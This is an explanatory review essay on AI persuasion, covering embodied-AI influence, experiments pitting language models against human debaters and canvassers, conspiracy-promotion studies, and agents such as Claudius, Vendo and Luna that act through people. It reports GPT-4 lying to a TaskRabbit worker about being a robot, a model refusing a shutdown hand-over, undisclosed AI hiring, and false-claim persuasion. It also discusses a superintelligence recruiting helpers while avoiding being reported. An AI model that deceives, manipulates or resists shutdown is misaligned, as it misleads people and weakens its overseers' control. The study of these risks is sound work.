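Rosenberg cites a study in which people who debated OpenAI's GPT-4 were more likely to move towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The study supports his claim that AI can out-argue people. It doesn't test what cameras would add, because the debates were in writing, but further experiments could. He proposes that regulators ban feedback loops whose purpose is persuasion, or at least bar platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions in real time.

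### How a body could add influence

Perlo and colleagues made robots central to the argument in 2025. They sorted the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social groups. The physical group covers accidents and deliberate harm, such as when someone gets past a robot's safety training and makes it attack people. Risks related to control over people are spread across the other three groups rather than having their own. Surveillance and propaganda are informational risks, dependence on the owners of robots is an economic one, and attachment and authoritarian rule are social ones. Together, these suggest four ways a body might give a persuader more influence.

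People might become attached to a robot they live with. Perlo and colleagues expect physical presence and human-like features to deepen the dependence that some people already feel on chatbots, and they think people may fall in love with robots and be distraught when an update changes them. This would increase influence only if a body produces more attachment than a voice on a phone does, the attachment lasts, and it carries over to opinions that have nothing to do with the robot. Experiments with robots in the same room give some support to the first premise, although they measured compliance and liking over short periods, not attachment. The third premise looks the weakest, since many people love their spouse but vote for a different party. *Risks from AI persuasion* says that partners probably do have a large influence on each other's views, but that good data on this were hard to find.

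A robot could also learn more about its owners. Unlike a fixed security camera, which sees one room, it can follow people through the house and record their routines, quarrels and visitors, so it would plausibly collect information that a phone misses. It is doubtful that this would make the robot's messages more persuasive, because a phone already holds its owner's messages, searches and location, and details of household quarrels might add little. The information must also reach whoever writes the messages, which depends on the product's design and on privacy law.

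Some of the data robots collect would be useful for controlling people without making any argument more convincing. Someone who learns of an affair or a hidden illness can threaten to reveal it. Perlo and colleagues worry that officials or company insiders could get access to the data and use it to silence critics or gain power for themselves.

Perlo and colleagues argue that people may come to depend on the owners of robots for goods and services, and that those who can't afford a robot may have to rent one. An elderly man whose rented robot helps him out of bed and brings him his medicine would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that operates it, even if nobody there ever threatened him. A chatbot can't create this kind of dependence by itself because it can't do physical tasks.

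The company has this power only if the man can't easily switch to a competitor or a human carer, the company can give some customers worse service than others, and he believes his opinions or behaviour might affect his care. The first two conditions depend on markets and law, so whether they hold will differ between countries. Researchers could test the third by studying whether people who depend on a machine become more reluctant to contradict it or criticise its maker.

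The last of the four routes is force. If robots could watch people and punish them, a government would not need its messages to be convincing. Robots could also reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade, because an authoritarian government needs police and soldiers to carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse. The argument depends on robots becoming capable and numerous enough to replace many police and soldiers, on one authority being able to command the robots, and on the robots obeying orders that people would reject. Experiments on persuasion can't test these predictions about engineering and politics.

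### Persuading people to act for a machine

Bostrom's scenario runs in the opposite direction, from persuasion to physical action. It requires much weaker persuasion than controlling a population, because the AI needs only one helper and can ignore everyone who refuses. If each person it asks has a probability *p* of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is:

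1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If only one person in a thousand would agree to some odd errand, an AI that asked 5,000 people would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one helper. The same AI would look harmless in an experiment that measured average opinion, because almost everyone would refuse.

By the same calculation, the AI would struggle to keep its requests secret. If one person in a thousand would report the request to the police or the AI's developer, there is also a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 5,000 would do so. The AI would do better if it could identify likely helpers in advance, or make each request look so ordinary that nobody thought of reporting it.

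Swindlers already show that some people will run errands for people they have never met, so that part of the argument needs little further proof. It is less certain that an AI can find a helper with the right skills and access, split a dangerous task into steps that look innocent, and get the helper to do them correctly. People have since begun to test some of these premises by giving AI agents money and tasks that require human help. For a task as hard as Yudkowsky's, the AI also needs a plan that works, which it cannot get through persuasion.

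### Harari's argument that AI needs no body

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the strongest case against worrying about robots in particular. In his April talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) argued that science fiction had misled people about what makes AI dangerous. In films, machines need consciousness and the ability to move around the physical world before they threaten anyone. He thought AI was still far from having either, but could be dangerous without them. People use language to create laws, money, religions and nations, so a machine that masters language can influence all of them. He expected AI to form intimate relationships with people and use that intimacy to change their opinions. It would not have to send killer robots, because it could get humans "to pull the trigger".

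Harari made the same argument in an essay, *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation* (2023), and explained it in an interview, Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He told Gardels that humans are powerful because very large numbers of them can cooperate, which requires them to agree on laws, norms and plans. Information connects them, so whoever shapes it can also shape how they cooperate.

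Mastering language is different from having authority. A language model can write a flawless court judgment, but nobody has to obey it unless a judge signs it, and bailiffs enforce it because they recognise the judge's authority. Harari could reply that this recognition is also a story, and that AI might change the story or persuade the judge. That is possible, but whether AI can do so is an empirical question that the importance of language to courts and banks doesn't settle.

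Even if Harari is right that AI doesn't need a body to control people, a body could still add to the risk. A con artist can empty someone's bank account by telephone, but one who also has a key to the house is more dangerous. Harari's examples mostly concern what people believe, whereas dependence and force can control people without changing their beliefs.

How much a body adds to the risk of manipulation and control may depend on how persuasive AI already is. If a machine could talk almost anyone into almost anything, as Bostrom's superintelligence might, it could get whatever physical help it needed from people, and giving it a robot would make little difference. If it usually failed to persuade people, control over someone's meals, medicine or front door might give it influence that it could not get by talking. Someone who doubts that AI is very persuasive therefore can't conclude from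 that alone that robots are safe.

### Whose goal the machine serves

Rosenberg's loop, like a thermostat, works the same way whoever sets its goal, and he mostly has companies and governments in mind. In that case, the AI needs no aims of its own, only an owner who wants to influence people, can update the machines and expects to get away with it. The routes through dependence and force fit this case best, since they resemble what powerful employers and governments already do. Competition, consumer law, courts and elections could all restrain such an owner, though a government that commanded enough robots might be able to ignore the last two.

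A machine that pursues its own ends must also have a goal that conflicts with what people want, plan over long periods and hide what it is doing from its developers. Bostrom argued that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In his view, a project that controlled a superintelligence would have great power, but the machine would be the more immediate source of that power and might turn against its makers. Laws against manipulative advertising would do little to stop such a machine. Its developers would have to make sure its goals were safe, or keep it under control.

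A system can also manipulate people when no person or machine set out to do so. Burtell and Woodside cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had not intended the model to persuade him of this, and he lost his job after he went public. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns more generally that companies which train AI on customers' approval will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear. The maker of a household robot might train it to keep customers subscribed, for instance, and the robot might learn that people with few visitors rarely cancel. It could then start discouraging its owner from inviting friends over, although nobody at the company had asked for that and the robot had no wider plan.

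## How persuasive AI proved to be in written conversation, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom, Rosenberg and Harari expected AI to become very good at persuading people. From 2023, researchers tested this by having language models argue with thousands of paid participants, almost always in typed chats. The models had no bodies and could not see the people they were talking to, so these experiments do not measure how much a body would add to AI's persuasiveness.

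### From parity to a lead

The first comparisons of AI with human persuaders did not clearly show that either was more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, that is half a point.

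The individual results varied widely, however. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, already old models, and seven had people read a single message instead of holding a conversation. Two measured only how effective the message seemed to its readers. Hölbling and colleagues suspected that the model, the format and the topic all mattered, but they had too few studies to separate their effects.

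Many of these experiments also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid theirs for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with money for correct answers, either alone or with a chat partner. The partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

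| Chat partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing for wrong ones. In a follow-up experiment, a DeepSeek model beat humans only at misleading people. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

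On the first question, people gave the persuader's answer about 13 points more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human. This lead fell by about a point with each further question, mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders after people had resisted them in the same way.

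An AI that misleads people about things they can check may therefore lose influence. But the AI in this study gave bad advice about half the time, and an assistant that lied once a month would be much harder to catch. The quiz also covered topics such as trivia and optical illusions, on which few people mind being corrected, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether people kept believing the false answers.

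In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a conversation of about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

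Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear. Knowing this may have made them more guarded, but they had also agreed to listen, which voters in a real campaign don't have to do. People may also rate a candidate more or less warmly without changing their vote.

### What made some models more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the largest studies in this field. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges, though participants could have left after two exchanges and still been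 paid.

Talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. The advantage was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. This may be partly because a nine-minute conversation contains far more argument than 200 words.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, if developers changed nothing except size, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones tested would gain only about 3 points. This fits Davis's doubt that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power over people.

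Developers change a lot between model releases, including post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025 were probably about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used tens of thousands of past conversations to teach one model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. A second model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the first model rated highest. Burtell and Woodside had expected AI persuaders to work this way. The method raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group can therefore build a persuasive AI without a large company's help or permission, though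 it needs data on which conversations changed people's opinions.

Tailoring arguments to the listener helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and political views. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. Rosenberg's feedback loop relies partly on such tailoring. He could reply that a profile is not a feedback loop and that none of these models could watch the person's face. His argument would then rest on the sensors, whose effect the experiment did not test.

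The researchers also tested eight instructions about how to argue. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than two methods that campaigners value: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long conversation about personal experience.

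The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

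False claims probably don't make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no better. The more likely reason that persuasion and false claims go together is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of true ones.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), was a much harder test of AI against people. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals before and after a typed conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

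The human persuaders came from four groups. The first were ordinary online workers. The second came from a four-round tournament of 1,154 such workers, in which only the best advanced. The third were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The fourth were canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour. All but the first group competed for a top prize of £1,000.

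| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These leads use the AI's average effect over three experiments, about 12.9 points. Even the debaters had only about two-thirds of that effect.

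Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each worker and debater, because group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The best was a debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, well below the AI's. The researchers adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average, because a person who holds a couple of dozen conversations can do well by luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 expected by luck alone.

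The AI also won over more of the people who had opposed the proposal at the start. After talking with it, 48% of them supported the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans.

Some of the rules made the humans' job harder by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. The canvassers were also typing, though they normally do this work by talking. They were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas much real persuasion comes from people we already trust, such as friends, doctors and colleagues. The results show that AI is better than these experts at typed argument with strangers, which is a narrower skill than persuasion in general.

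### Slowing the AI to human speed

Earlier experiments suggested that AI may have been winning simply because it had higher throughput, meaning that it could deliver more words in the same time. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14.

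Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways. They tried to make the humans better and, separately, made the AI slower.

For the first, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and used more facts. Their effect on opinions rose by about a point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

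The second test took more work to set up:

1. The researchers measured the debaters' pace. An average reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second.
2. They delayed each of the AI's replies by a varying amount that averaged 92 seconds.
3. They told the AI to write about as much as a debater. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to cancel out earlier errors.
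4. They compared the slowed AI with the coached debaters and with the same AI at full speed, all in the same experiment.

The daily correction in the third step used this formula:

requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length the researchers wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations finished. Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 after half the conversations. The request for the next day is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. Over the whole experiment, the AI averaged 55 words.

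Slowed to this pace, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The AI was 4.2 points more persuasive at full speed than when slowed, although its conversations had about the same number of turns at both speeds.

So throughput seems to account for the AI's lead over the best humans in the experiment. The test changed length and delay together, however, so it can't tell us how much each one mattered. People might have lost interest while they waited, for example. A tie with coached champions is also a very good result for software that can hold thousands of conversations at once, and nobody who uses AI to persuade people by text has a reason to slow it down. (A voice would slow it anyway, since reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes.)

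### How many claims, and how many of them true

Writing more words let the AI include more facts. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this number, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

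People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this account. When the AI slowed down, people rated it about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for making strong arguments and for teaching them something. Its ratings for being enjoyable and for making people feel understood fell by about half as much, but people found it more human.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. Champion debaters apparently persuade more with each claim, perhaps because they choose the ones that matter to the listener. The researchers also never randomly assigned the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy conversations could explain part of their persuasiveness.

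Liu and colleagues had suggested that AI was also more persuasive because it sounded confident. In their quiz, Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more than people did, and this seemed to explain part of its lead. In the debater experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans but still won. A confident tone may help with a trivia question, where the listener has little else to judge by.

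Persuasion depended heavily on the number of claims, but false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones and left them feeling that they had learned just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The participants' answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

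The people in the quiz experiment reacted to false arguments only when they were already confident of the right answer. Few people know the relevant figures about housing or immigration policy, and a person in a chat has little chance to look up 37 of them.

The AI's false claims often made its persuasion partly manipulative rather than purely rational, even though its instructions were to provide information. In the election experiments, the models also made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, warned that AI could spread "uneven inaccuracies" because of imbalances in the models' knowledge.

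### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Other researchers told AI to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory, which was nearly always false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued in favour and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, so arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage on average. However, 16% of people who heard the case against moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. People also thought the AI that promoted the theory was more collaborative and had stronger arguments than the one that argued against it.

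Any safeguards OpenAI had built in did not stop the standard version of GPT-4o from doing almost the same. It promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, and belief in it rose by 11.9 points.

When Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. The share of clearly false claims made for the theories fell from about 23% to 6%. In roughly one conversation in seven, the model did not make the case for the theory, and often argued against it as it went through the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as it had been without the instruction.

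The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A model's reply can include the fact that a government once ran a secret programme but omit that the programme was unrelated to the topic, leading the reader to the wrong conclusion. This is harder to police than lying because a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

The accuracy instruction also has an obvious weakness, which is that whoever wants to mislead people can leave it out. It protects the public only if developers build something like it into the model. A further experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

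| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction. So a developer can make a capable model that resists this use, though in early 2026 most had not. Such resistance would not stop ordinary political persuasion. The later GPT-5.4 was one of the models that argued about UK policy in the debater experiments.

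More reassuringly, Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below where it had started. When people drafted a social media post about the theory, hearing the case against it cut the share who would publish something in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

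However, participants received the corrections immediately after the deception, along with an admission that the AI had misled them. People deceived outside an experiment may never get either. All participants had also chosen a theory they were unsure about, so the results may not apply to people who firmly reject one. The posts were never published.

### Signatures and donations

A campaign or a fraudster usually needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models, in conversations of about seven minutes, asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Those who agreed gave their name and email address on a separate website. The share who signed was higher than among people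 who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and their effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures added 23.7 points. It let the AI combine several techniques, such as asking for a small commitment first or helping people plan exactly when they would act.

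This is limited evidence that changing people's minds and getting them to sign are separate effects. With only 15 and eight data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And the experiments compared versions of the AI, not individual people, so people whose minds changed may still have been more likely to sign.

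Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, which helps to explain the pattern. The AI was getting sympathisers to act, which an AI looking for a willing helper would also need to do.

The last experiment in the debater study tested charitable giving. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. This time the AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7p more after talking with a canvasser and about 21p more after talking with the AI.

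Signing a petition and giving away a pound are real behaviours, but neither requires much sacrifice. The researchers had also given participants the pound a moment earlier, and people part more easily with money they have just received. These results don't show whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or change their vote. All the participants were paid to have the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique.

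### Arguing back

AI may be more persuasive than people partly because people argue with it less. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases and argued against whatever view the participant started with. Those who thought they were talking with AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

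Tomaino's explanation is that people don't think AI can change its mind. Some said it has no real opinions, and others said its position is fixed in advance. Either way, there seems to be little point in objecting. People who don't object also don't rehearse the reasons for their own view.

The random assignment makes this finding more convincing than a similar earlier one. FBK Magazine reports that in a debate experiment with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to agree with it. But they were guessing, and some may have decided it was an AI because it had just persuaded them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a related effect that Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu found with written messages. People were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI, which they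 considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

Exercise times are an uncontroversial subject, and people may defend their religion or their party against a chatbot as fiercely as they would against a person. If Tomaino's explanation is right, making an AI seem more like a person could weaken its influence, because people would argue with it more. Labels that identify AI might not protect people, and could make them argue less.

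### What was left months later

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation, but a few measured them again later. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

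The debater study had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policy proposals again.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The humans' effect was indistinguishable from zero. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI or the canvassers did not donate detectably more than the control group.

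People worried about AI persuasion can point out that a single 14-minute chat with a stranger, on a subject people hear about all the time, still had an effect most of a year later. Sceptics can answer that six-sevenths of the effect had gone by then, and that an election campaign would have to reach people shortly before the vote. The 1.9 points also measure agreement with a policy, not votes. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked with the AI were no more or less likely to return than those who had talked with a human, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

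Weekly conversations, a form of the repeated contact that *Risks from AI persuasion* had stressed, might keep the effect near its initial level or strengthen it. The effect might also wear off, as Claude's influence did over ten quiz questions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations with AI, and some stayed close to their original convictions however often they heard opposing arguments.

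## AI that gets people to act for it, 2023 to 2026

In the petition experiments, an AI asked people to do something on a website that took a minute. Painting a wall or carrying a parcel takes more effort, but an AI doesn't need a robot to get such things done, because it can ask people to do them, pay them or lie to them.

Four facts matter in each case: whether the AI itself chose to deceive anyone, whether the deception worked, whether the person acted because of payment or persuasion, and whether there was any physical result. Press reports tend not to distinguish between them.

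### What happened in the CAPTCHA test

The CAPTCHA deception that El-Sayed and colleagues describe comes from a test of GPT-4 on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do errands. OpenAI published a short description in 2023. Cox, in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, quotes its last line, "The human then provides the results", which makes the test sound successful. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, later published a full record, *The TaskRabbit example*, which describes a less impressive outcome.

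The researchers arranged much of the test. They told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out each command it typed and described the resulting page in text.

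The model wrote the advertisement, which honestly explained what 2Captcha does. It offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after they started chatting. The login page then showed another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass it to another copy of itself, but a researcher deleted the plan and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle without asking why. When a second puzzle appeared, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether "Mary" was a robot.

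The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then it claimed to have a vision impairment. Nobody had suggested the lie, although the fake name had already set the model up to pose as a person. The worker sent the solution five minutes later. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before going back to enter the solution, but the CAPTCHA had expired by then. The researcher ended the test there.

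The worker kept helping after the lie, but it is unclear whether the lie was needed. The worker had already opened an account and solved one puzzle for a paying stranger, and might have solved the next one even if the agent had admitted to being an AI. Researchers could test this by running the same errand many times and having half the agents admit what they are.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a model in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 tried, unprompted, to deceive a real software maintainer into approving a change. The maintainer refused.

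### An office shop whose customers did the manipulating

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave a model a longer and vaguer job. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. Claudius didn't have to persuade anyone to stack the shelves, because people at Andon Labs had already agreed to do it.

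Staff did most of the persuading. They talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, price cuts on items it had already quoted for, and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

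Claudius also gave customers false information. For a time it asked them to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it began to insist that it was a person and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Neither episode looks like deception. When employees pointed out that software can't wear a blazer, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, so it was at least acting as though its claim were true.

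Andon Labs expanded the scheme to seven vending machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). By December, newer models, better software and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times had largely ended the weekly losses at Anthropic's shops, according to Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). A person still had to approve each purchase.

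Staff could still fool the new version. After they made unsupported claims about an office vote, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the organisers had to take the business back from him. Another employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead. Claudius and a second AI agent, which acted as its boss, were ready to go ahead until someone told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

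Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems. If so, the problems matter beyond vending machines, because anyone who can persuade an agent can also use its budget and workers. Andon Labs and Anthropic also put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and it too was soon giving things away. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes that agent as "quickly manipulated".

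*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later agent that resisted manipulation better. About 25 Fortune journalists tried to get Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference, to misbehave. It refused to order guns or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official. It also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand over to a human. It was reasonable to refuse a prankster, but it would be alarming if Vendo refused the same request from its operator. Vendo did its buying job less well, losing track of several orders, recording purchases it hadn't made, and ordering everything in a rush the night before the conference.

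### Agents that hired strangers

The people who restocked Claudius's fridge worked for Andon Labs, the company that had built the system. Andon Labs later let its agents recruit outsiders. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes an office agent called Bengt, whose task was to get a gym assembled. Bengt found a worker online, gave instructions by phone, watched the progress through a camera, paid, and left a good review, but did not tell the worker that it was an AI. A capable robot could have assembled the same gym.

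In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, which had $100,000 and a company card. Luna posted job listings and held phone interviews, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports, and hired two full-time workers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*, Luna told applicants that it was an AI only when they pressed it, for instance by asking it to turn on its camera, and it treated suppliers the same way.

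This is milder than what GPT-4 did, because Luna admitted being an AI when asked, while GPT-4 denied being a robot. But an applicant who didn't ask could have gone through the whole interview believing they were talking to a person. It's hard to say how much that mattered, since the applicants wanted a job and the job was real.

Luna's power over its staff was also smaller than the headlines suggested. In August, news outlets reported that an AI had fired someone for the first time. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs eventually told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon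 Labs employs all the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

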